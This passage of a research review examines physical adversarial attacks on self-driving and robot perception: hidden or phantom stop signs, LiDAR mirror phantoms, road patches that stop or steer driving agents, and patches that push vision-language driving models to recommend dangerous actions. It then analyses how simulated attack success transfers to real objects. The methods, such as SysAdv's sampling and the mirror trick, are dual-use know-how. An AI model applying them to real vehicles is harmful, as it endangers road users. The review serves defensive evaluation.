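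The highest success rate, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLOv2, is also misleading because it weights all nine distance bands equally, including the five beyond 20 metres, where the detector never found either the patched sign or the ordinary one. Scored the same way, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

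The researchers then designed SysAdv, which changes how an attacker optimises the patch in two ways. First, it samples sign sizes according to how often a car records them. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, but a car moving at constant speed records a sign at width s in a number of frames proportional to 1/s², so a width of 20 pixels is four times as common as one of 40. Second, it optimises the patch only for the distances that matter, from the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign to the last point at which the car can still stop. The table shows how often the car then ran the sign.

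| Attack and detector | Speed | Original patch | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points, excluding combinations in which the car also ran an unaltered sign. Higher speeds favour the attacker because the car has to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

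The original patches' violation rates of zero depend on hard braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues reduced the deceleration to 3.4 metres per second squared, the braking distance at 35 mph rose from 20 to 36 metres. The original FTE patch then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. An earlier adversarial T-shirt also led to collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% with SysAdv. The finding that existing attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to stop signs when the car brakes late and hard.

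### Mirrors and a phantom vehicle

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, also took measurements before simulating, but with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. If a pulse bounces off a mirror 5 metres away and hits a wall 7 metres from the mirror, the sensor records an object 12 metres away, straight behind the mirror. The attack uses about $60 worth of mirror tiles and needs no computed pattern.

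The researchers drove towards the mirrors at 8 km/h in a car park, varying the mirrors' tilt and area. They subtracted LiDAR scans made without the mirrors to isolate the false points. They then fitted formulas for the false object's position, its number of points and its chance of appearing. For example, the number of points follows a bell curve with distance, and doubling the mirror area multiplies the number of points by about 2.4.

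In CARLA, a program used these formulas to add the false points to each simulated LiDAR scan. With all three mirror arrangements listed in the results, the car made an emergency stop and the vehicle behind ran into it.

The researchers returned to the car park with a Kia Soul running Autoware. With six mirror tiles, the detector reported a vehicle with 74% confidence, and in autonomous mode the car stopped for it. At a tilt of 30 degrees, the phantom vehicle appeared only within a few metres and made the car brake abruptly, while at 60 degrees the car stopped well before the turn. The real test confirmed the unnecessary stop at 8 km/h. The collision occurred only in simulation, where the first car was travelling at over 25 km/h and a simple car-following program controlled the second.

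*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that links closed-loop tests in CARLA to laboratory robots and commercial cars, but the short paper gives no success rates.

### Signs that commercial cars remember

A tracker deletes a sign within seconds once it is no longer detected, but some commercial cars store it for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They again used RP2, SIB and FTE, but designed the patches to fool two public detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

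Two of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign worked (6.67%). Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors that the attacks did not target.

To find out why, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, meaning that the system stores a detected sign and its location until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

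Memorisation makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose an approach lasts four seconds and the car needs one second to store a sign. A hiding attack with an 80% chance of success in each second has to succeed in all four, so its overall chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so a 20% chance in each second gives it an overall chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

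Wang, Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning for chances that vary along the approach:

hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)

Here h and a are the success rates in each stretch of road, and m is the number of stretches in which the car could store a sign. By this measure, the original RP2 attack's success rate falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, even against the detector it was designed for. SIB's hiding attack falls from 87.1% to 45.1%, while its appearing attack reaches 87.6%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same patch in the same light will tend to work in all of them or in none, which would help hiding attacks and weaken appearing ones.

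Memorisation cannot fully explain the commercial results. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks against it, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. The attacks' poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own models probably matters at least as much.

The low test speed also made the attack harder. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), so an approach from 50 metres took about 22 seconds. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for the whole approach only about 10% of the time. At 30 mph, the approach would take less than four seconds, and the attack would succeed 68% of the time.

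### Stopping and steering complete driving agents

In the tests so far, the attack went through a sign detector or a LiDAR sensor. Many newer driving agents use one neural network to turn camera images into a planned path or driving commands. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, from November 2025, tests three of these agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails). All three are open-source entries to the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition in which agents drive set routes through simulated towns. For the main tests, the researchers placed patches on the road and left the agents' code and settings unchanged. They assumed the attacker knows the neural network but not the rest of the agent.

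TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, the positions the car should reach next. To stop the car, the optimiser searches for a patch that moves all the waypoints towards the car's current position. To steer the car, it searches for one that turns them towards a chosen angle.

The stopping patches worked on all three agents. In control tests, TCP drove normally over a patch of random noise and over a patch optimised without allowing for changes in colour, lighting and resolution. It stopped only for the patch optimised to allow for these changes. The result was the same in three trials.

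But these patches emit their own colours, as noted earlier, so CARLA's lighting did not affect them. The allowance covered brightness changes of only about 10% either way, whereas the shade in the earlier pavement example removed 70% of the light. A painted road patch would also get wet, dirty and worn. The stopping result therefore shows how the agents respond when the pattern reaches the camera almost intact, but gives little evidence of whether real paint could achieve this.

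The steering attacks failed at first, even with this advantage. On a straight road, the patches made TCP's network predict waypoints leading left into the oncoming lane, but the agent did not steer that way. TCP and NEAT both ignore the waypoints if they point too far from the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the target instead.

To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still made its right turn without the rules, and the researchers think this was because of its PID controller. They calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

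The rules, as described, replace the steering angle but not the speed, which probably explains why the stopping attacks still worked. Extra rules can also cause errors in ordinary driving, as GPS-based rules did in earlier work that the paper cites.

### A display that adapts to the car behind

A fixed patch on the road gives the attacker one attempt. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of its target. The attacker prepares patches for five steering angles, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. During the drive, a rear-facing camera monitors the target and a program switches to whichever patch should correct the target's course, so this is also a closed loop, with the attacker as the controller.

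The tests covered 39 diversions in CARLA, each with one to three junctions. An attack counted as successful if the target came within 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination. It succeeded on 34 diversions against TCP and 34 against SimLingo, an agent built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Some failures occurred because the simulator crashed.

The attack on TCP had a different task from the failed steering attacks, so their results do not necessarily conflict. The road patches had to force the car out of its lane, while the screen guides it onto another legal road and can correct each deviation. An agent might also tend to follow the vehicle in front, so the success rate measures the combined effect of the lead car and its screen.

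Weather and light still affected the attack. On one route, the target followed the whole diversion in 11 of 14 combinations of the two. In two of the other three, heavy rain blurred the patch, and in the third a low sun reflected off the back of the lead car and changed the patch's colours.

### Pedestrians who walk alongside the car

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) also kept the pattern in view by moving it. They perturbed a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would report a stop sign, and printed it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. The picture on one T-shirt was too small to make the car stop, so they split it between two pedestrians, with the two halves lining up from the camera's position. In some tests the pair walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed.

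The target was SimLingo. Of the 27 agents the researchers considered, they found that only SimLingo reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none. The table shows how many times in ten runs the car came to a full stop while reporting a stop sign.

| T-shirts | One pedestrian, moving | Pair, standing | Pair, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
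| Perturbed camellia | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pair's movement clearly affected whether the car stopped. With the standing pair, the car never stopped, even though SimLingo reported a stop sign more often (an average of 25.8 times per run, compared with 22.3 for the moving pair). Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the moving pair kept slowing the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

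The benefit of the perturbation is much less certain. The difference between five stops in ten runs and three in ten could easily be chance (p = 0.65 in Fisher's exact test). The agent also reported stop signs about as often for the ordinary flower as for the perturbed one. On YOLOv5, the detector used to design the pattern, the perturbation raised the success rate from 0.66% to 32.57%, but most of this advantage may have been lost with a different model and a moving car, so an ordinary red flower of the right size might work nearly as well.

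### Recommendations from vision-language models

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three other driving systems built on vision-language models: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one CARLA scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the system accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it turn right into a concrete barrier. The attack used only the systems' answers and took about 6,000 queries per patch.

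The systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of sampled frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive samples on average, so a vote over three to five samples would not have removed them. The billboard is visible from 80 metres, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds at the stated 85 km/h. With samples half a second apart, that allows about seven samples, but the paper describes 8 to 12, so the exact duration of the errors is unclear.

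LeapVAD's results suggest that a driving model can recognise a pedestrian and still recommend accelerating. Its answers mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so they must have done both in at least 16.6%. The true share of frames in which it recognised a pedestrian but recommended accelerating may be smaller, because the researchers searched the answers for keywords and counted "crossing" as a mention of a pedestrian.

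Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they score recommendations and do not report how often the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. *ReasonBreak* (2026) counts such incidents for driving models that produce both written reasoning and a planned path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which part of the input the attacker changed. The effect on how often the car left the road was harder to measure, because this often happened without an attack. A perturbation could even prevent one incident by pushing an already unstable car onto a different path, though the car might then fail in another way.

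## How well simulated success predicts success on real objects

Most of the attacks described so far worked in a simulator or on digital images, and far fewer worked on real objects. Measuring how well one result predicts the other requires testing the same attack in both settings under matching conditions. Few studies do this, and some that claim transfer to the real world report no success rates on real objects.

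### Five parts of the gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, review how well robots trained in simulation cope with the real world. They separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in results:

performance gap = |J(simulation) − J(real world)|

J is the average performance of one fixed system. For an attack, J can be the attack success rate (ASR). The sim-to-real gap is then a performance gap, the difference between the ASR in simulation and the ASR on real objects.

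The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. A simulator without rain gives the right ASR for an attack that rain does not affect. A simulator can also give the right ASR by accident, if its simulated paint makes the attack look stronger and its simulated camera makes it look weaker by the same amount.

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the gap between simulation and reality into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, which suits robots that push and grasp things. For attacks on a car's cameras, it is more useful to sort the causes by where they arise along the path from the painted surface to the vehicle.

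| Part of the gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Ink, gloss, light and weather | A real sticker has its own shine |
| Sensor | Lens, noise and image processing | Denoising removes a faint pattern |
| Geometry | Shape, position and viewing path | A poster curls, or a sign leans |
| Victim model | The network under attack | The car runs a different detector from the one tested |
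| System | Everything after the detector | A tracker bridges a few missed frames |

Better graphics can reduce only the first three. Most of the earlier attacks on commercial cars failed even though the signs and the light were real, probably because of the victim model and the rest of the system.

A detector trained on photographs may be less accurate on rendered frames, as standard models were on the images from CARLA-GeAR. An attack on a detector that already makes more errors on these frames will look stronger in simulation than it is.

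### Three kinds of agreement

A paper's claim that an attack transfers can mean that the same patch worked at least once both in simulation and on real objects, that the success rates were similar, or that several attacks ranked in the same order by success rate.

| Attack | Real objects | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 48% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 52% |

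All three attacks work in both simulators. Simulator 1 overestimates every success rate by 30 percentage points but ranks the attacks correctly. Simulator 2 gets the average success rate right, at 50%, but ranks the attacks in reverse order. Simulator 1 is therefore more useful for deciding which attack to defend against first, even though its rates are much too high.

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a measure for this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

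r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

They use xᵢ and yᵢ for the results of the i-th control policy in simulation and in reality, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. With attacks in place of policies, r is +1 for Simulator 1 and −1 for Simulator 2. They point out that if r is low, an improvement in simulation may have unpredictable effects on a real robot, so developers still have to check most changes on the hardware.

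In the toy-car results for R-PGA described earlier, the correlation between AP50 in CARLA and AP50 on the toy car is about 0.94 across the five paint schemes, even though the two scores for one texture, DTA, differ by almost 0.5. The simulator separated strong textures from weak ones fairly well but predicted their actual scores poorly. However, the correlation is based on only five points, and most of it is due to the ordinary paint and DTA, which both scored far above the rest on the toy car.

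The simulated and real views also have to match. In a paired comparison, each real photograph has a simulated counterpart that shows the same patch on the same object from the same position. Without pairs, the simulated and real success rates can differ just because the real camera was closer to the object than the virtual one.

### Seven scenes, photographed and rendered

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, contains the most thorough paired comparison so far. Its researchers rebuilt seven real scenes as 3D Gaussian splats, the soft ellipsoids that R-PGA also uses. Each scene had one target. Three of the targets were road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the other four were a laptop, a book, a binder and an envelope. For each scene, the researchers did the following:

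1. They photographed the unaltered object from many positions and built the splat scene from the pictures.
2. They chose one picture, the anchor view, and optimised a patch that made an image classifier give a label of their choice.
3. They inserted the patch into the splat scene.
4. They printed the same patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it from many positions.
5. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the splat scene from there.

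There were about 305 images per scene, or roughly 2,100 in all.

Inserting the patch is difficult because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. A patch that floats in front of the sign can look right in that view but wrong in all the others. The program therefore fits a plane to the front of the object, puts new splats on it, and limits how far they can drift from the plane. It recolours the object's existing splats but does not move them. In other views, it penalises any change outside the patch.

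The researchers also tested an overlay, for which they transformed the flat patch for each position and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for all three versions.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Renders | Overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
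| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The clearest difference is in close views from the side, where the overlay worked about 60% of the time but the printed and rendered patches almost never worked. The paper's explanation is that the overlay kept the patch's frontal appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera moves to the side. An overlay that used the exact positions of the patch's corners would have narrowed correctly, so this result probably makes careful overlays look worse than they are.

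In the photographs taken from beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch succeeded 0.19% of the time at less than a metre and 66.89% of the time between 1 and 3 metres, a higher rate than from the front. Viewing angle alone cannot explain this. Perhaps different objects dominate the two groups, since there were only seven patches and a single book or sign could determine the rate for a whole group.

### Errors that cancel

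*AdvScene* sums up the agreement in one figure:

consistency = 1 − |ASR in renders − ASR in photographs|

Over all images, the difference is 0.70 percentage points, so the consistency is 99.30%. The same formula gives 93.54% for the overlays, even though they were off by 60 points in the close side views.

The formula compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Success rates on the renders were 4 points too low in close frontal views and 5 too low in side views at 1 to 3 metres. Beyond 3 metres they were 17 points too high from nearly straight ahead (42.17% compared with 24.70%) and 15 too high at moderate angles. With the eight rows weighted equally, the mean absolute error was 6.3 points for the renders, nine times the headline difference, and 19.0 for the overlays, so the renders are still clearly better.

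Even a perfect match between the success rates in a row would not show that the photographs and renders succeed in the same views. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 45 photographs and 46 renders fool the classifier. The consistency is then 99%, but the number of pairs in which both images have the same outcome could be as high as 99, or as low as 9 if every successful render is paired with a failed photograph. If success in one were independent of success in the other, about half the pairs would have the same outcome. The researchers have the matched images, so they could easily count these pairs, and the count would be much more informative.

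The errors at longer range matter most for driving. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even when it brakes hard, but the renders were already unreliable beyond 3 metres. In both rows beyond that distance, the overlays were closer to the photographs than the renders were, although they were too low where the renders were too high. The paper suggests that the object covers fewer pixels at longer range, so small errors in the rebuilt scene or in the camera's estimated position have a larger effect. Its later experiments rely on the near and medium distances, where the agreement was better.

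The attack targeted an image classifier, and the dispute over stop signs showed that an attack on a classifier may have no effect on a detector. The seven scenes therefore validate the method only for bold patches on a classifier within about 3 metres. The method probably does not work for faint perturbations, because the rendered patches differed from the digital originals by an average of 0.10, or about 26 steps out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

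### The operational envelope

A single success rate hides where an attack works. *AdvScene* proposes to report the patch's operational envelope instead, which is the set of views in which a fixed patch succeeds:

E = {θ in Θ such that S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one view, Θ is the set of all views considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A view has nine settings: three for the direction the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for zoom and image shifts.

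The envelope matters because two patches with the same ASR can affect a car differently. Suppose a car drives towards a sign, from 40 metres away to 10, at 10 metres per second and records 20 frames per second, 60 in all. One patch works only between 16 and 12 metres, which is 8 frames in a row. Another works in 8 frames spread evenly over the approach. Both have an ASR of 13%. With the Apollo settings given earlier, the tracker deletes a sign after six consecutive misses, so it loses the sign with the first patch and keeps it with the second.

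To estimate envelopes, the researchers rendered 2,457 views of each scene, with 91 values for each of the nine settings and three slightly varied versions of each value. They changed one setting at a time from the anchor view. A patch that still works after a 20-degree turn or a doubling of the distance may fail when both happen together, as they do on a real road.

The experiments used 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, the latter from the self-driving car company Waymo. In the Waymo scenes, the patches were meant to hide the sign from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Because a detector can miss a distant sign without any attack, the paper reports the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it. If a detector misses the patched sign in 50% of views and the clean sign in 20%, the gain is 30 points.

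The gain fell off faster in the Waymo scenes than around single objects, and it fell unevenly. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, and the anchor view was already oblique, so the sign became more oblique or moved towards the edge of the picture only when the camera moved in one direction. The same patch also worked over a different range of camera positions on each detector, so a patch that fools both in the anchor view may fool only one of them a few metres further on.

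The evidence for these results is weaker than the evidence from the seven photographed scenes. Nobody attached the patches to the signs that Waymo's cars had filmed, so there are no photographs to check the renders against. The validation covered neither detectors nor attacks that hide an object. The gain is also measured against a bare sign, and a random pattern of the same size might hide some signs too.

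Researchers can use the same method to compare ways of making a patch. Patches optimised without expectation over transformation (EOT) had almost no success outside the anchor view. Randomly changing position, size and perspective during optimisation greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked, but random blur, noise and compression alone left success close to zero. Larger patches worked more often but failed at the same extreme distances and angles.

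The paper also finds that the non-printability score hardly changes the envelope. This finding needs more caution because the test took place entirely in rendered scenes, where no printer altered the colours. The test therefore could not show whether the score helps with printed objects.

### Segmentation models and driving patches

Earlier comparisons between CARLA and real objects concerned semantic segmentation. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches in CARLA and in the real world in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). According to a survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), patches made with EOT were more robust than ordinary ones in both settings. The two settings therefore ranked the methods the same way, but with only two methods to rank, unrelated tests would agree half the time.

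The survey also reports that the patches lowered the models' accuracy, but that the models were not easily corrupted, unlike the classifiers and detectors in other studies. A follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that both digital and real patches had a visible effect, but often only in the area around the patch. A billboard patch can therefore lower a model's accuracy in simulation by spoiling the labels of the billboard and the wall behind it, while a pedestrian across the street may keep the correct label.

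*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) tested an attack developed in simulation on 100 real images of simple shapes, with ten views of each of ten arrangements. In one example, a printed patch made the model label a cylinder as a cube. The model had been trained only on simulated images, so its own labels for the real ones were noisy. The example shows that a patch developed in simulation can work in the real world, but a model trained on street photographs might have resisted it.

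*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, from April 2026, presents an attack called AdvAD and tests it digitally, in the CARLA simulator and on real objects. In the digital test on one large set of photographs, the average precision of three detectors was 28.3% with the AdvAD patch, 56.3% with random noise and 50.5% with a plain white patch. For the other two settings, the paper shows pictures of trucks in CARLA with the patch on their rear or side panels, and of printed patches on cars and people outdoors and indoors. It gives no success rate or number of trials for either setting, and the simulated scenes do not match the real ones.

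The paper nevertheless concludes that the attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in the physical world. The pictures show only that the patch worked at least sometimes in each setting. They cannot show how often it worked, or whether the white patch would have done as well on the same truck.

### Textured objects and a robot arm

*Beyond the Patch* (March 2026), a study of robots, provides better numbers. Lee, Yoon and colleagues attacked a neural network that steers a robot's gripper towards a target using images from a camera on the robot's wrist. They optimised adversarial textures for nearby objects so that the gripper would go to the wrong object. They varied the lighting at random during optimisation to prepare the textures for the real world.

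They then printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and tested them with a real robot in two settings. The target was a soup can in setting A and a cube-shaped object in setting B. Each simulated rate comes from 500 episodes and each real rate from 30 trials. The real trials used five starting positions for the gripper and six positions for the object. "Redirected" means the gripper reached the adversarial object, and "missed" means it failed to reach its proper target.

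| Setting and object | Redirected, simulation | Redirected, real | Missed, simulation | Missed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 85.4% | 63.3% |

The real rate was lower in all eight comparisons. Across the four rows combined, the textures redirected the real gripper in 71 of 120 trials (59%), compared with 74% in simulation. The attack clearly still worked on real objects. Lee and colleagues call the loss slight, but it reached 23 points in setting B.

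With 30 trials, a rate of 60% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The differences in setting A could therefore be due to chance, while those in setting B are larger than chance would usually produce. This contrast could not be predicted from the simulation's average rates, which were almost identical for the two settings. The cylinder had a higher rate than the cube in both settings, in simulation and in the real trials, but in setting B the real difference was a single trial.

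The 500 simulated episodes did not start from the same 30 arrangements as the real ones. Running those 30 in the simulator would have shown whether the failures occurred in the same places. The comparison also lists no real trials with an ordinary cube or cylinder. Because the real robot may sometimes miss its target without an attack, the "redirected" figures are more trustworthy than the "missed" ones.

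Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, although they did not test these separately. Lighting probably contributed, because the textures redirected the gripper in 37% of real trials in setting A and 33% in setting B when a monitor cast changing light on the scene, compared with 47% to 57% under steady dim or bright light. In simulation, which included bright and dim scenes, the rates were 77% in setting A and 68% in setting B.

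The gripper started less than a metre from the objects and moved slowly towards them, so the numbers do not apply to roads. The study is still useful for driving research because it reports the same measure in simulation and on real objects, which few studies of cars do.

The label "physical" can also mislead. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked robot models that follow natural-language instructions, and their main table has "simulated" and "physical" columns. In one case, the robot's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75% in the "simulated" column and to 40.25% in the "physical" column. Both figures come from episodes in a simulator, without a printed patch. "Physical" here means that the researchers optimised the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots, so the columns differ in the model used to design the patch.

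### When rankings survive and attacks on other models do not

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) aimed to make physical comparisons between patches fairer. Their patches group neighbouring pixels into areas of uniform colour, which survive better when the image shrinks. They pasted these patches and the older AdvPatch into photographs of people and ran the detector YOLOv2. Its average precision fell from 92.2% with random noise to 25.0% with AdvPatch, and to 22.2% and 16.3% with two versions of the new design.

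The physical test used life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory, with the patches shown on a screen in front of them, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The screen can switch between patches without moving, so every patch appears in exactly the same place and light. Results can therefore be paired across patches, but not between the digital and physical images. The test also doesn't cover the effects of printing the patches.

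The new patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles, so the ranking from the digital tests largely held. But the curves had large spikes at some distances, and the best patch sometimes changed from one distance to the next, so testing at a single distance might easily have reversed the ranking.

The patches did much worse against detectors they had not been designed for. On digital images they still worked against several of these, lowering the average precision of the small detector YOLOv5n to 27.5% and 33.9%. Bagley and colleagues ran the same tests with the cardboard figures and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". They explain that the patches lost effectiveness when used physically, which made the poor transfer between models worse.

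The disclosure is commendable, but the missing numbers are the ones a car maker would most want, because a roadside attacker faces an unknown model and a real camera at once. If each reduces the attack's effect, an attack that works against either one alone can fail against both together. Other researchers may have left similar failures out of their papers entirely, in which case the published record makes attacks look more transferable than they are.

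### What a simulated success implies

Optimising an attack in simulation can produce one that relies on a flaw in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same problem in robot training, where a control policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. The FCA car texture hid the car in its original renderer but not in Unreal Engine 4. An attack could likewise depend on a highlight that real paint does not produce, or on a fine pattern that a real camera would blur.

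Publishing only the best-scoring patch can also exaggerate the drop in ASR between simulation and reality. Suppose a researcher makes 20 equally good patches, tests each in a few simulated views and publishes the one with the highest ASR. That patch scored highest partly by luck, so its ASR will probably fall in any new test, even in the same simulator. Testing it again on fresh simulated views would separate this effect from those of printing and lighting.

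Testing in a second renderer is an easy way to check for the first kind of error, because two programs are unlikely to share the same flaw. Comparing the adversarial pattern with random patterns in the same views tests whether its design matters at all. Photographs of the real object are still needed, because no renderer models the printer and most leave out much of the camera.

### What a simulated failure implies

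Simulated attacks give stronger evidence of vulnerability when they succeed than of robustness when they fail, because a model is vulnerable if any patch works, and a simulation tests only the patches that somebody tried.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 200 carefully made patches would work on a real street. Suppose 90 of those 100 succeed in simulation, and so do 30 of the 100 that would not work on the street. A patch that succeeds in simulation then has a 75% chance (90 in 120) of working on the street, while a patch that fails in simulation has a 12.5% chance (10 in 80).

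Failure in simulation is quite reassuring for a single patch, which then has a 12.5% chance of working in the real world. But if an attacker prints 20 patches that all failed in simulation, the chance that at least one works is 93% (1 − 0.875²⁰), assuming their chances are independent. Patches from one method tend to fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 12.5%.

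An attacker can also learn from a failed real-world test. Aljalbout and colleagues give a standard procedure for moving robots out of simulation that ends with testing in the real environment, adjusting the simulator to fit the results and training again. An attacker could do the same with a patch. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they fed photographs of their printouts back into the optimisation.

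The attacker needs a suitable model and camera for this, and the earlier results on commercial cars suggest that a good substitute for the car's own model is hard to find. A defence tested only in simulation should not rely on that difficulty, because a manufacturer cannot know who will eventually obtain the model. To support a claim of safety, testers would have to carry out this attack themselves with printed patches and the car's own camera, improving it over several rounds.
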